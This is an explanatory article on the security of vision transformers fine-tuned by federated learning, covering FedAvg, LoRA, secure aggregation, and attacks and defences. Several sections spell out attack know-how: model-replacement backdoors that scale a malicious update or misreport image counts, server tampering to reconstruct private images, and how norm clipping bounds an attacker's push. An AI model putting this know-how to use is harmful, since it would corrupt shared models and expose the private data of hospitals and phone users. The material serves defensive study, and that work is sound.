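# Security and Robustness of Vision Transformers Fine-Tuned by Federated Learning

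## Vision transformers and how they are fine-tuned across many clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each client, such as a hospital, a phone or a company, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines these changes and sends out the next version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard method with phones in mind, because they hold photographs and typed text that are too private or too bulky to collect.

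A vision transformer is a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of small squares, roughly as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that this works well when the model is pretrained on enough images. Models pretrained on the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet collection performed worse than convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, but those pretrained on 14 million to 300 million images performed better. Few organisations own a collection that large, so most users download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images for their task.

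Even the smaller set can be hard to assemble. In *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare*, Tupper and Gagné (2025) cite restrictions on sharing and pooling patient data, and propose that hospitals instead use federated learning to fine-tune a common model.

### One image through the network

Much of the work on federated fine-tuning uses ViT-B/16 ("Base" size, patches of 16 by 16 pixels), which also serves as the example here. Its input is usually a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which the network cuts into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since each pixel has three colour values. A learned linear map, the patch embedding, turns these numbers into a vector that in this model also has 768 entries.

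The result is a list of 196 vectors, or tokens, that do not record where each patch was in the image. The network therefore adds to each token a learned positional embedding for its place in the sequence. These embeddings are part of the pretrained model, so whoever supplies the model also sets them. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) uses this control to recover private images. An additional class token, which corresponds to no patch, goes at the front of the list, and its final state serves as the network's summary of the whole image.

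The 197 tokens then pass through twelve blocks of the same structure. The first half of a block is self-attention, in which every token takes in information from all the others. The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how strongly the first draws on the second. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the output for each token is the weighted sum of the values:

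$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row, and d is the length of a query. ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these operations in parallel, called heads, each with d = 64, and another matrix mixes their outputs. The second half of the block is a two-layer network that processes each token separately, widening it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then narrowing it back to 768. Each half adds its output to its input.

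After the last block, the model uses only the class token to make its prediction. A single linear layer, the classification head, converts the token's 768 numbers into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Everything before the head is called the backbone. For a new task, the user replaces the head with a new one that has one output per class.

Attention does not favour neighbouring patches by design. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, so a small mark in one corner can influence distant tokens in early layers. In a convolutional network, by contrast, information spreads outward from each pixel layer by layer.

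### One federated round

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t the server picks a random subset of clients, P, and sends them the current parameters θ. Each selected client k trains on its own images for a fixed number of passes, arrives at its own version of the parameters, and uploads the difference between that version and the one it received. This difference is its update, Δₖ. The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of training images, nₖ:

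$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \sum_{k \in P} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in P} n_k$$

This rule is called federated averaging (FedAvg). Suppose three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 images, and their updates to one parameter are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. The shared parameter moves by 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10. Some systems give every client the same weight, which would move the parameter by about 0.17.

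Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two copies of a small digit-recognition network on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when the copies started from different random parameters, but it fitted the full training set better than either copy when they started from the same ones. FedAvg meets this condition because clients start each round from a shared model. With a pretrained backbone, that model is already useful in the first round.

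### What the clients train and upload

In the formula, θ can be the whole model or only part of it. The participants can agree to train a small set of parameters and leave the rest as downloaded. That choice determines how much each client sends, which values a dishonest client can alter, and which values a curious server can read.

Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. In head-only training, the backbone stays frozen and clients train only the final linear layer. This uses few resources, but the backbone's features cannot adapt to the new images.

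Adapters are small modules added inside the blocks of a frozen backbone. An adapter reduces each token to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the token's original length and adds it to the token.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the model's architecture and restricts how its weight matrices can change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed it for language models in *LoRA*, hypothesizing that the change a new task requires has a simple structure. A pretrained matrix W stays frozen, and training learns a change ΔW = AB. For a 768 × 768 matrix, A has 768 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 768 columns. The rank r is often between 2 and 32. A token x that produced xW now produces xW + xAB, usually with a fixed scaling factor on the second term. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. (Hu and colleagues write the product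 as BA because they treat tokens as columns.) Practitioners commonly apply LoRA only to the query and value matrices of each attention layer.

Prompt tuning freezes the backbone and adds a few learned tokens to the input sequence, alongside the image's own tokens (Jia, Tang and colleagues, *Visual Prompt Tuning*, 2022). The "shallow" version adds them only at the first block, while the "deep" version adds a new set at every block. In non-federated training, deep prompts beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 tasks. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) attributes the interest in federated prompt tuning to the heavy communication needed to send whole transformers back and forth.

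For ViT-B/16 with ten classes, the backbone has 85,798,656 parameters and the head has 7,690 (768 × 10 weights and 10 biases), so full fine-tuning trains 85,806,346 parameters. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2025), a study of backdoors in this setting, gives 85.9 million for the model, which matches the count when a set of rank-2 LoRA matrices is included.

With LoRA of rank 2, each adapted matrix needs 2 × 768 numbers for A and as many for B, which makes 3,072. There are two such matrices in each of twelve blocks:

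12 × 2 × (2 × 2 × 768) = 73,728

The head adds 7,690 parameters, for a total of 81,418. At four bytes per parameter, one client's upload shrinks from 343 megabytes to about a third of a megabyte, a factor of roughly 1,050. McMahan and colleagues took 1 megabyte per second as a typical upper limit for a phone's connection. At that speed, the upload takes about a third of a second instead of almost six minutes.

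| Method (ViT-B/16, ten classes) | Parameters trained | Upload per client per round |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85,806,346 | 343 MB |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1,187,338 | 4.75 MB |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 302,602 | 1.21 MB |
| Deep prompts, ten per block | 99,850 | 0.40 MB |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 81,418 | 0.33 MB |
| Head only | 7,690 | 0.03 MB |

The saving need not cost much accuracy. An early comparison, by Sun, Khalid and colleagues (2022), in *Conquering the Communication Constraints to Enable Large Pre-Trained Models in Federated Learning*, spread the 100-class image set CIFAR-100 over 64 clients, eight of which took part in each of 50 rounds. Full fine-tuning of ViT-B reached 91.7% accuracy, deep prompts 89.8%, adapters 87.7% and head-only training 72.5%. On a set of tissue images far from the pretraining data, prompts scored 86.5% and full fine-tuning 85.4%, which is a tie given the spread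 between runs. (Their figure of 328 MB for a full upload counts 2²⁰ bytes to the megabyte and agrees with the one above.)

### Models that match images with text

Many recent systems start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on pairs of images and captions. It has one encoder for images (a vision transformer in the versions relevant here) and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. To classify an image, the user writes each class as a short phrase, such as "a satellite photo of a forest", and picks the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the image's vector. This method needs no classification head, and the model can attempt a new task without fine-tuning, which is known as zero-shot use.

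Prompt tuning often means something different for CLIP than it does for a plain vision transformer. CoOp, the best-known method, puts learned vectors before the class name in the text encoder's input and leaves the image encoder and its input unchanged.

*On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (Lösche, Büyüktaş and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on satellite images from eight European countries, with each client holding the images from one country. The experiments used a larger CLIP than the Base model above. Full fine-tuning required sending 427.62 million parameters per round (about 1.7 gigabytes), LoRA of rank 8 required 1.08 million, and CoOp required 46,848 (61 vectors of 768 numbers). On a precision score for images with several labels, untuned CLIP reached 26.2, CoOp 66.5, full fine-tuning 78.3 and LoRA 79.1.

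Full fine-tuning also removed much of CLIP's earlier ability. The fully fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.6% to 7.8%, while the LoRA version kept 75.1%. However, a forward pass took slightly more computation with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, because LoRA uses extra matrices alongside the original ones.

### Two medical examples

In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, pretrained on 15 million figures and captions from the biomedical literature. Four public chest X-ray collections served as clients, two from the United States, one from Vietnam and one from Spain. Each client uploaded 1.13 MB of LoRA parameters per round for five rounds.

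Performance was measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged over the five findings that all four collections label. The untuned model scored 0.687 and the federated one 0.802. The best model trained on a single collection scored 0.776, and a model trained on all the data in one place scored 0.812. However, the Spanish collection did better with its own model (0.887) than with the shared one (0.859). The results come from a single random seed on a research benchmark, not from a working hospital network. Poudel and colleagues had to depart from plain FedAvg because averaging the A and B matrices separately does not give the average of their products.

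*FedCC* (Di Matteo, Moccia and colleagues, 2026) used 10,970 ultrasound frames from routine clinical examinations of 58 pregnant women at three Italian centres. The task was to locate the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The centres kept a pretrained vision transformer, DINOv2, frozen and exchanged only LoRA matrices and a detection head, which reduced the number of parameters exchanged from 24.4 million to 2.9 million. This reduction is much smaller than in the table above, at least partly because a head that draws boxes is far larger than one that outputs ten scores.

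### Uneven data

Hospitals differ in their patients and scanners, and countries differ in their landscapes. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. Clients can also hold very different amounts of data. In the X-ray study, the largest collection had 153,182 training images and the smallest had 12,000. When Poudel and colleagues merged separately trained adapters just once, equal weights gave a better result than weights by size (0.781 against 0.743), because weighting by size let the largest collection dominate.

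Uneven data cause client drift, in which local training moves clients' models in different directions. A client with mostly forest images shifts its copy of the shared model towards forests, and the longer it trains before the next average, the further the copy shifts. The resulting loss of accuracy depends heavily on how many clients take part in a round. Sun and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 among 16 clients and compared an even split with a skewed one. When all 16 took part in every round, skew lowered the accuracy of full fine-tuning from 93.7% to 93.5%. When only two took part, skew lowered it from 93.3% to 87.0%, and head-only training lost almost 14 percentage points.

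Most experiments create the unevenness artificially. For each class, the researchers draw the clients' shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls the skew. With a large α, every client gets nearly the same mix of classes, while with an α close to zero, a few clients get most of the examples of a class. Sun and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-100. Vuillod and colleagues used 0.9, which they regard as fairly homogeneous. The choice of α matters for security as well as accuracy, because when honest updates differ more from one another, it is harder to tell a malicious update from that of a clinic with unusual patients.

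### The threats and two basic measures

*Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2026) sorts attacks on federated learning by when they happen. Poisoning and privacy attacks happen during training, and evasion happens when the finished model is in use. Five kinds of attack matter for fine-tuned vision transformers.

- Untargeted poisoning corrupts the training data or the uploaded parameters in order to make the shared model worse in general (many papers speak of Byzantine attacks).
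- A backdoor is a planted behaviour: the model works normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present.
- Gradient inversion reconstructs a client's training images from the update that the client sent.
- Membership inference works out whether a given image was among a client's training data.
- An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered at test time, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an already trained model misreads it.

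An attacker can create adversarial examples without access to training, but planting a backdoor requires some influence over the model before anyone uses it. Sami and colleagues note that, of the two privacy attacks, gradient inversion is more worrying in one respect, because the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the images. In membership inference, the attacker must already have a candidate image and tests whether it was in the training data.

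Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of images carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label. A backdoor experiment has to report both. A model that gives the attacker's label to every image has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10%, so ordinary testing would reveal the problem. If the images used to measure attack success include some that truly belong to the attacker's chosen class, a sound model labels those correctly and, with the same ten classes, has an attack success rate of about 10% even without a backdoor.

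## Who controls the updates, and what each party can do

A dishonest party's place in the system determines whether it can poison a model, read private images or fool the finished classifier. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), a study of privacy attacks on language models, describes an attacker by whether it is a client or the server and whether it is semi-honest or malicious. A semi-honest party (usually called honest-but-curious if it is a server) follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. A malicious party breaks the protocol. Fine-tuning also involves the supplier of the pretrained model, and the finished model has users who may not have helped train it.

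The table below lists what each party can do. Secure aggregation, in the server's row, is an optional cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

| Party | Can change | Sees | Cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Its images and labels, its local training, its upload | The shared model in each round it joins | Other clients' data and uploads, the combining rule |
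| Colluding clients | The same for every member, in a coordinated way | Their pooled data and updates | Honest clients' data and uploads, the combining rule |
| Server | The choice of clients, the combining rule, the parameters it sends out | Every update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Clients' images, the content of their uploads |
| Supplier of the pretrained model | The backbone, before the first round | Nothing of the training, unless it has another role | Updates, the combining rule |
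| User of the finished model | The images it submits | Predictions, and the weights if it has a copy | The training |

One organisation can have several roles. A hospital is usually both a client and a user. Sami and colleagues assume that the server also pretrained the backbone.

### What a client decides alone

The server chooses the rule for combining updates, but each client alone decides what it uploads. If a clinic uploads a rank-2 LoRA update of 81,418 numbers, the server can measure the update's size and compare the update with those from other clinics. It cannot verify that the numbers came from training on genuine, correctly labelled images, because the images stay at the clinic. Under FedAvg, the clinic also reports how many images it has, which determines the weight of its update.

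A dishonest client can alter its images or labels, change training settings such as the learning rate, or rewrite the finished update (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025). In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning as one in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. In federated learning, a client can carry out model poisoning by sending malicious updates.

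Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues explain in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). Poisoned data still pass through the normal training code, so they can produce only updates that the code could compute from some set of examples. For instance, the gradient of max(x, y) with respect to x is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. An attacker who edits the upload can write in any number, but first has to break into the client's software, whereas one who poisons data may need only mislabelled photographs on a phone.

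A client may sabotage the shared model for its own advantage. *FedThief* (2025) describes a participant that uploads harmful parameters but computes the correct ones for itself, so it keeps a good private model while everyone else's gets worse. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because someone must later add the trigger to an image.

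Even a client that follows every rule has more power than an ordinary user, because it holds a full copy of the model and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. An ordinary user may only be able to submit images and read the predictions, which NIST calls black-box access. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) describes a client that uses its copy of a vision transformer to design road-sign stickers that mislead every other vehicle running the same model. The paper proposes hiding part of the calculation in a protected area of the client's processor. Such areas held as little as 30 MB, while the largest transformers took up more than 500 MB, so only the first layers would fit.

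Colluding clients can pool their data and coordinate their uploads. Several of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues catalogue also assume that the colluders see the honest clients' updates before sending their own. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that this is impractical, because the attackers would have to wait for the slowest honest client and could miss the round's deadline.

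In a very small federation, though, a client can work out another client's honest update afterwards. If two hospitals take part with equal weights, either can recover the other's update by doubling the change between two successive shared models and subtracting its own update. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, since the calculation uses only the shared models and the hospital's own update.

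### What the server and the supplier can do

A malicious server can rewrite the shared parameters before sending them to clients. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes that clients load these parameters without checking them, but that the server cannot add or reconnect layers or change the activation functions. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, describes other options, such as sending different models to different clients or enrolling fake clients that the server controls.

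Sami and colleagues point out that phones often train at night, while charging, so the owner is unlikely to notice if this kind of tampering ruins the training.

The limit on changing the architecture holds only if the server does not also control the clients' software. Hospitals can agree on the training code and inspect it beforehand. For a phone app, the same company may well write the code and run the server.

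The supplier acts only once, before the first round, and may be a company or university with no connection to the federation. Its influence depends on how much of its model remains intact after training. Fine-tuning differs most from training from scratch in this respect.

### What changes when the model is pretrained

In federated fine-tuning, every client starts from the same working backbone. Often anybody can download this backbone, so an attacker can study it and rehearse an attack before joining. A model trained from scratch, by contrast, starts with random weights and may need hundreds of rounds to become useful. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. A dishonest client falls slightly short of this definition because it knows the model completely but not the honest clients' images.

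With rank-2 LoRA, a client also uploads only about a thousandth as many numbers as with full fine-tuning, so a dishonest client has fewer to alter and a curious server has fewer to read. Sami and colleagues still recovered images from LoRA updates after tampering with the backbone, so smaller uploads don't guarantee privacy.

Training for the task takes few rounds. The chest X-ray study by Poudel and colleagues used five, with updates from all four collections in each round. A dishonest hospital in such a federation could send a harmful update in every round, but it would have only five chances. If it waited until the last round, no honest training would follow to weaken the effect.

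The server may already have data for the task. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a small convolutional network goes through general pretraining, centralized fine-tuning, and then federated fine-tuning. The server keeps some images from the centralized stage as a reference for judging the clients' updates, which it could not do if it were training from scratch on data it had never had access to.

Safety depends on whether the backbone's supplier can be trusted. LoRA and prompt tuning keep the backbone frozen, so anything the supplier hid in it remains there through every round. Screening the clients' uploads is unlikely to reveal the problem, because honest clients with clean data send normal-looking updates. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) makes this argument about a starting model whose data came from a compromised generative model. Its tests used a convolutional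 network and a small language model. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand this kind of supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

### Secure aggregation with three clients

FedAvg needs only the sum of the clients' contributions, so secure aggregation can hide each one from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which the server does not know. One client adds the mask to its contribution and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total.

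Suppose clients A, B and C want to contribute weighted updates of 0.05, 0.10 and −0.05 to one parameter. A and B agree on the mask 0.70, A and C on −0.30, and B and C on 0.45.

| Client | Contribution | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +0.70 − 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.10 | −0.70 + 0.45 | −0.15 |
| C | −0.05 | +0.30 − 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Sum | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The server receives 0.45, −0.15 and −0.20, none of which resembles the client's real contribution, but their sum is correct. For any number of clients, with xᵢ for client i's contribution and mᵢⱼ for the mask that clients i and j share, the upload is

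$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji}$$

Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Every masked value is then equally likely, so a single upload reveals nothing. Each pair of clients needs to share only a short secret key, from which both generate the same masks for all the parameters.

Phones can lose their connections, and a client that drops out leaves masks in the sum. If C drops out before uploading, the other two uploads add up to 0.30 instead of 0.15. Clients therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance. If enough clients remain, they can use these pieces to help the server remove the leftover masks.

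Secure aggregation does not protect A's contribution if B and C collude with the server, because they can subtract their own contributions from the sum. A server can also do this alone by filling the round with fake clients. Shi and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation generally works against an honest-but-curious server but is not sufficient against a malicious one.

### The conflict with inspection

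The masks also protect a client that submits a poisoned update. If C contributes −5 instead of −0.05, the total becomes −4.85. The server can see that something is wrong but not which client caused it, and a more careful attacker would keep the total plausible. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and cannot stop clients from submitting adversarial updates.

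Many defences against poisoning require the server to see each client's update. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), which is for language models, checks every client's LoRA matrices for signs of malicious training and suppresses suspicious updates. Ordinary secure aggregation hides those matrices from the server, so whoever sets up a federation has to decide whether to worry more about the server or about the clients.

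In practice, many systems may have neither secure aggregation nor a defence against poisoning. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Seven offer secure aggregation, including four of the industrial ones. Only three list any defence against poisoning. Two list both, but a user may not be able to switch on both in the same round.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

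Recent work tries to avoid the conflict by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let the server verify that hidden numbers obey a rule without seeing them. The rule is usually a limit on size, which would catch the −5 in the example above.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) gives a full protocol of this kind. Each client encrypts its update and attaches a proof that the update as a whole and each number in it are within set size limits. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and adds up the remaining encrypted updates. A random group of clients, which hold pieces of the keys, then gives the server just enough information to decrypt the total.

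This takes three message exchanges, regardless of how many clients take part. The closest earlier protocol, ACORN-robust, needs at least three times as many exchanges. Two other predecessors, RoFL and ACORN-detect, must abandon the aggregation when they detect cheating, so one malicious client can hold up training.

Armadillo still assumes an honest-but-curious server, and its test settings allow for at most 5% malicious clients. The length of the update is a more immediate obstacle for vision transformers. Ma and colleagues designed the protocol for small models and tested updates of up to about 16,000 numbers. Training only the head of ViT-B/16 on ten classes would produce an update of 7,690 numbers, which is within that range. A rank-2 LoRA update is about five times as long as the longest update tested, and a full update is more than 5,000 times as long. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning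 therefore brings this sort of protection much closer to being practical, though nobody appears to have shown it working on a vision transformer.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses commitments, which fix a value so a client cannot change it later. Clients rescale their updates to a standard length, then commit to every number and to the original length. An extension adds proofs that the rescaled update has the standard length. The design also uses a type of digital signature that can stop one client from submitting several times.

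A malicious client can keep its update within the size limit and still push the model towards a backdoor. Proofs could in principle also show that the client carried out a training step correctly, but they would require more computation from the client, and a client that trained correctly on mislabelled images would still pass.

### How many clients are likely to be malicious

Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training. They list a few documented cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered samples to the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could submit, and none used federated learning.

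Researchers have often assumed very powerful attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier studies of untargeted poisoning typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at their estimate of $25 for a cheap device. They argued that a realistic attacker of a phone network could poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients and the uploads of at most 0.01%.

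They then tested those shares on convolutional networks, with plain averaging and no defence. Data poisoning lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. Model poisoning, with a tenth as many malicious clients, lowered accuracy to 73.4% on FEMNIST and 82.9% on CIFAR-10.

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly robust on this evidence. That seems too generous, given that one malicious client in 10,000 lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten percentage points. Their case is much stronger for systems with a defence, even a simple limit on the size of each update. With such a defence and 1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings. Armadillo's clients can prove that they respect this kind of limit, but the platform list suggests that few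 systems apply one. Shejwalkar and colleagues also did not study backdoors.

Later work has only partly followed the critique. Chen and colleagues agree that most attackers in the literature are unrealistic, but they use 1% to 10% malicious clients, at least ten times the earlier limit. *XFED* (2026), which presents a new attack, tests 1% to 30% malicious clients, including in a simulation with 10,000 clients, of which 1% take part in each round. *FIDELIS* (2025), which presents a defence, tests up to 45% malicious clients.

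| Source | Clients | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | 50–100 | 20–50% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, limits for phones | Thousands to billions | 0.1% (data), 0.01% (uploads) |
| *FIDELIS* | 50–150 | 5–45% |
| *XFED*, phone-like setting | 10,000 | 1–30% |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 1–10% |

The number of malicious clients and how often they take part both matter. Many experiments place a fixed number of attackers in every round, whereas a real server with many clients chooses participants at random. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server draws ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker would need to control about 70 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. They also put the chance of attacking five rounds in a row at one in 100,000.

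That last figure is right for one particular client but understates what a group can do. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds, and the chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

When Chen and colleagues repeated known attacks under random selection, with uneven data and unreliable devices, several became much less effective or noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. Results also varied more between data sets. Chen and colleagues used transformers only for text and convolutional networks for images, so the findings may not apply to fine-tuned vision transformers.

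In most medical work on federated vision transformers, the clients are institutions. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the size of such federations at two to 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. They found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting. They also considered model poisoning unlikely, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

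Contracts may well deter a hospital from cheating, but they do less to stop an intruder who has taken over its computers. The percentages from phone networks are also of little use here, because the smallest possible attack on a federation of four hospitals compromises 25% of the clients. Many defences assume that most clients are honest, and *FedNIA* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. In a federation of three centres, like the one in the fetal ultrasound study, two compromised centres are enough to violate that assumption.

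## How one client's update changes the shared model

Under FedAvg, a client's influence on the shared model depends on its weight in the average and on the size of its upload. If ten clients have equal weight, each update counts for one tenth. Suppose one of them is malicious and uploads m, while the other nine upload honest updates Δₖ. The server then changes the model by

$$\theta^{t+1} - \theta^{t} = \frac{m}{10} + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_k$$

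Averaging over ten clients shrinks the malicious update to a tenth of its size, but FedAvg doesn't limit the size of an update, so the attacker can multiply its own by ten before uploading it. Suppose a parameter is at 2.00, the attacker wants 2.50, and the nine honest updates average 0.01. An upload of 0.50 would move the parameter only to 2.059, while an upload of 5.00 would move it to 2.509. If the attacker does this for every parameter, the shared model becomes the attacker's model plus small changes from the honest clients.

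Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced this attack as model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a feature such as a racing stripe as birds. The server divided the sum of the updates by 100, the total number of clients, so the attacker had to multiply its update by 100 instead of ten. One malicious upload in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% and left accuracy on other images unchanged. Training on poisoned data without multiplying the update failed in the same one-round test. Over many rounds, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well with model replacement as one with 20% did with poisoned data alone.

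The attacker does not need to know the exact multiplier, because one that is too small still moves the model part of the way. If the server weights clients by their number of images, the attacker can also lie about that number. For example, if nine clients report 100 images each and the tenth falsely reports 900, the tenth client's update counts for half of the average.

### Limiting the size of an update

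The simplest countermeasure is norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update that is longer than a fixed limit τ:

$$\text{clip}(\Delta_k) = \Delta_k \times \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

Here ‖Δₖ‖ is the update's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a limit of 1, an update of length 0.6 stays as it is, and the server multiplies an update of length 5 by 0.2. Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the update keeps its direction. (The formula in the study by Vuillod and colleagues has a maximum where the minimum belongs, apparently a misprint.)

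With ten equally weighted clients, one client can now move the shared model by at most τ/10 per round, however large its upload. If the server instead weights clients by the number of images they report, the client that falsely reported 900 images could still move the model by up to τ/2.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* with a small convolutional network and handwritten digits from 3,383 writers. Each round had 30 clients, one of them malicious, and the attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a length (L2 norm) below 2. Limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the clipped updates helped.

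### How far a few clients can push the model

The experiments by Vuillod and colleagues on ViT-B/16 show what clipping leaves to the attacker. Their federation had 100 clients, five of them malicious, and the server drew ten at random for each round, weighted them equally and clipped their updates to a length of 1. On average, a round therefore included 10 × 5/100 = 0.5 malicious clients. The chance that a round included at least one was

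$$1 - \binom{95}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.42$$

About 34% of rounds had exactly one malicious client and 8% had more, while 58% had none.

Each malicious client could push the model by at most 0.1 in a round, so the expected push was at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per round. The expected total was therefore at most 1.5 over the study's 30-round attack window and 10 over its 200-round window. The model would move this far only if every malicious update reached the limit and pushed in the same direction, and honest training undid none of the change.

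Small federations give each client a much larger share. If one of four equally weighted hospitals is malicious and all four take part in every round, the malicious hospital can push the model by 0.25 per round under the same limit. Over five rounds this adds up to 1.25, almost as much as the five malicious clients could expect in 30 rounds.

The study also includes runs with two and ten malicious clients, which allow a rough check of this arithmetic. The table gives the number of rounds until the attack success rate reached 95% and the largest expected push up to that point.

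| Malicious clients (of 100) | Full fine-tuning: rounds | Full fine-tuning: largest expected push | LoRA, rank 2: rounds | LoRA, rank 2: largest expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 1.98 | 186 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 29 | 1.45 | 53 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.80 | 31 | 3.10 |

The number of rounds varies more than fivefold, but the total push varies by less than a factor of 1.5. So the total push seems a reasonable guide to how many rounds a clipped attack needs. The two methods are not directly comparable, because a length of 1 means something different for 85.8 million weights than for 81,418 trained parameters.

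The same problem makes it hard to choose a limit. In the digit experiment, a limit of 3 stopped the attack, even though, shared among 30 clients, it also allowed each malicious client a push of about 0.1. On the vision transformer, a push of 0.1 was enough for a backdoor. The two experiments used different tasks as well as different models, so a limit that worked in one federation may not work in another.

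### Poisoned data, edited uploads and the attacker's aim

Clipping removes most of the advantage of editing an upload over poisoning the training data, because multiplying the update by a large factor no longer helps the attacker. The attacker can still freely choose the direction of an edited update.

Clipping also limits what an attacker gains by poisoning more of its data. With five malicious clients and full fine-tuning, the attack needed 29 rounds to reach 95% whether those clients poisoned 25% or 100% of their images, which Vuillod and colleagues attribute to clipping. With rank-2 LoRA, however, poisoning all the images cut the time from 53 rounds to 33, about as much as doubling the number of malicious clients.

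According to Zhang and colleagues, attacks that change only the upload are mostly untargeted, while attacks that change the data, or both the data and the upload, are typically meant to produce a specific wrong answer, as a backdoor is.

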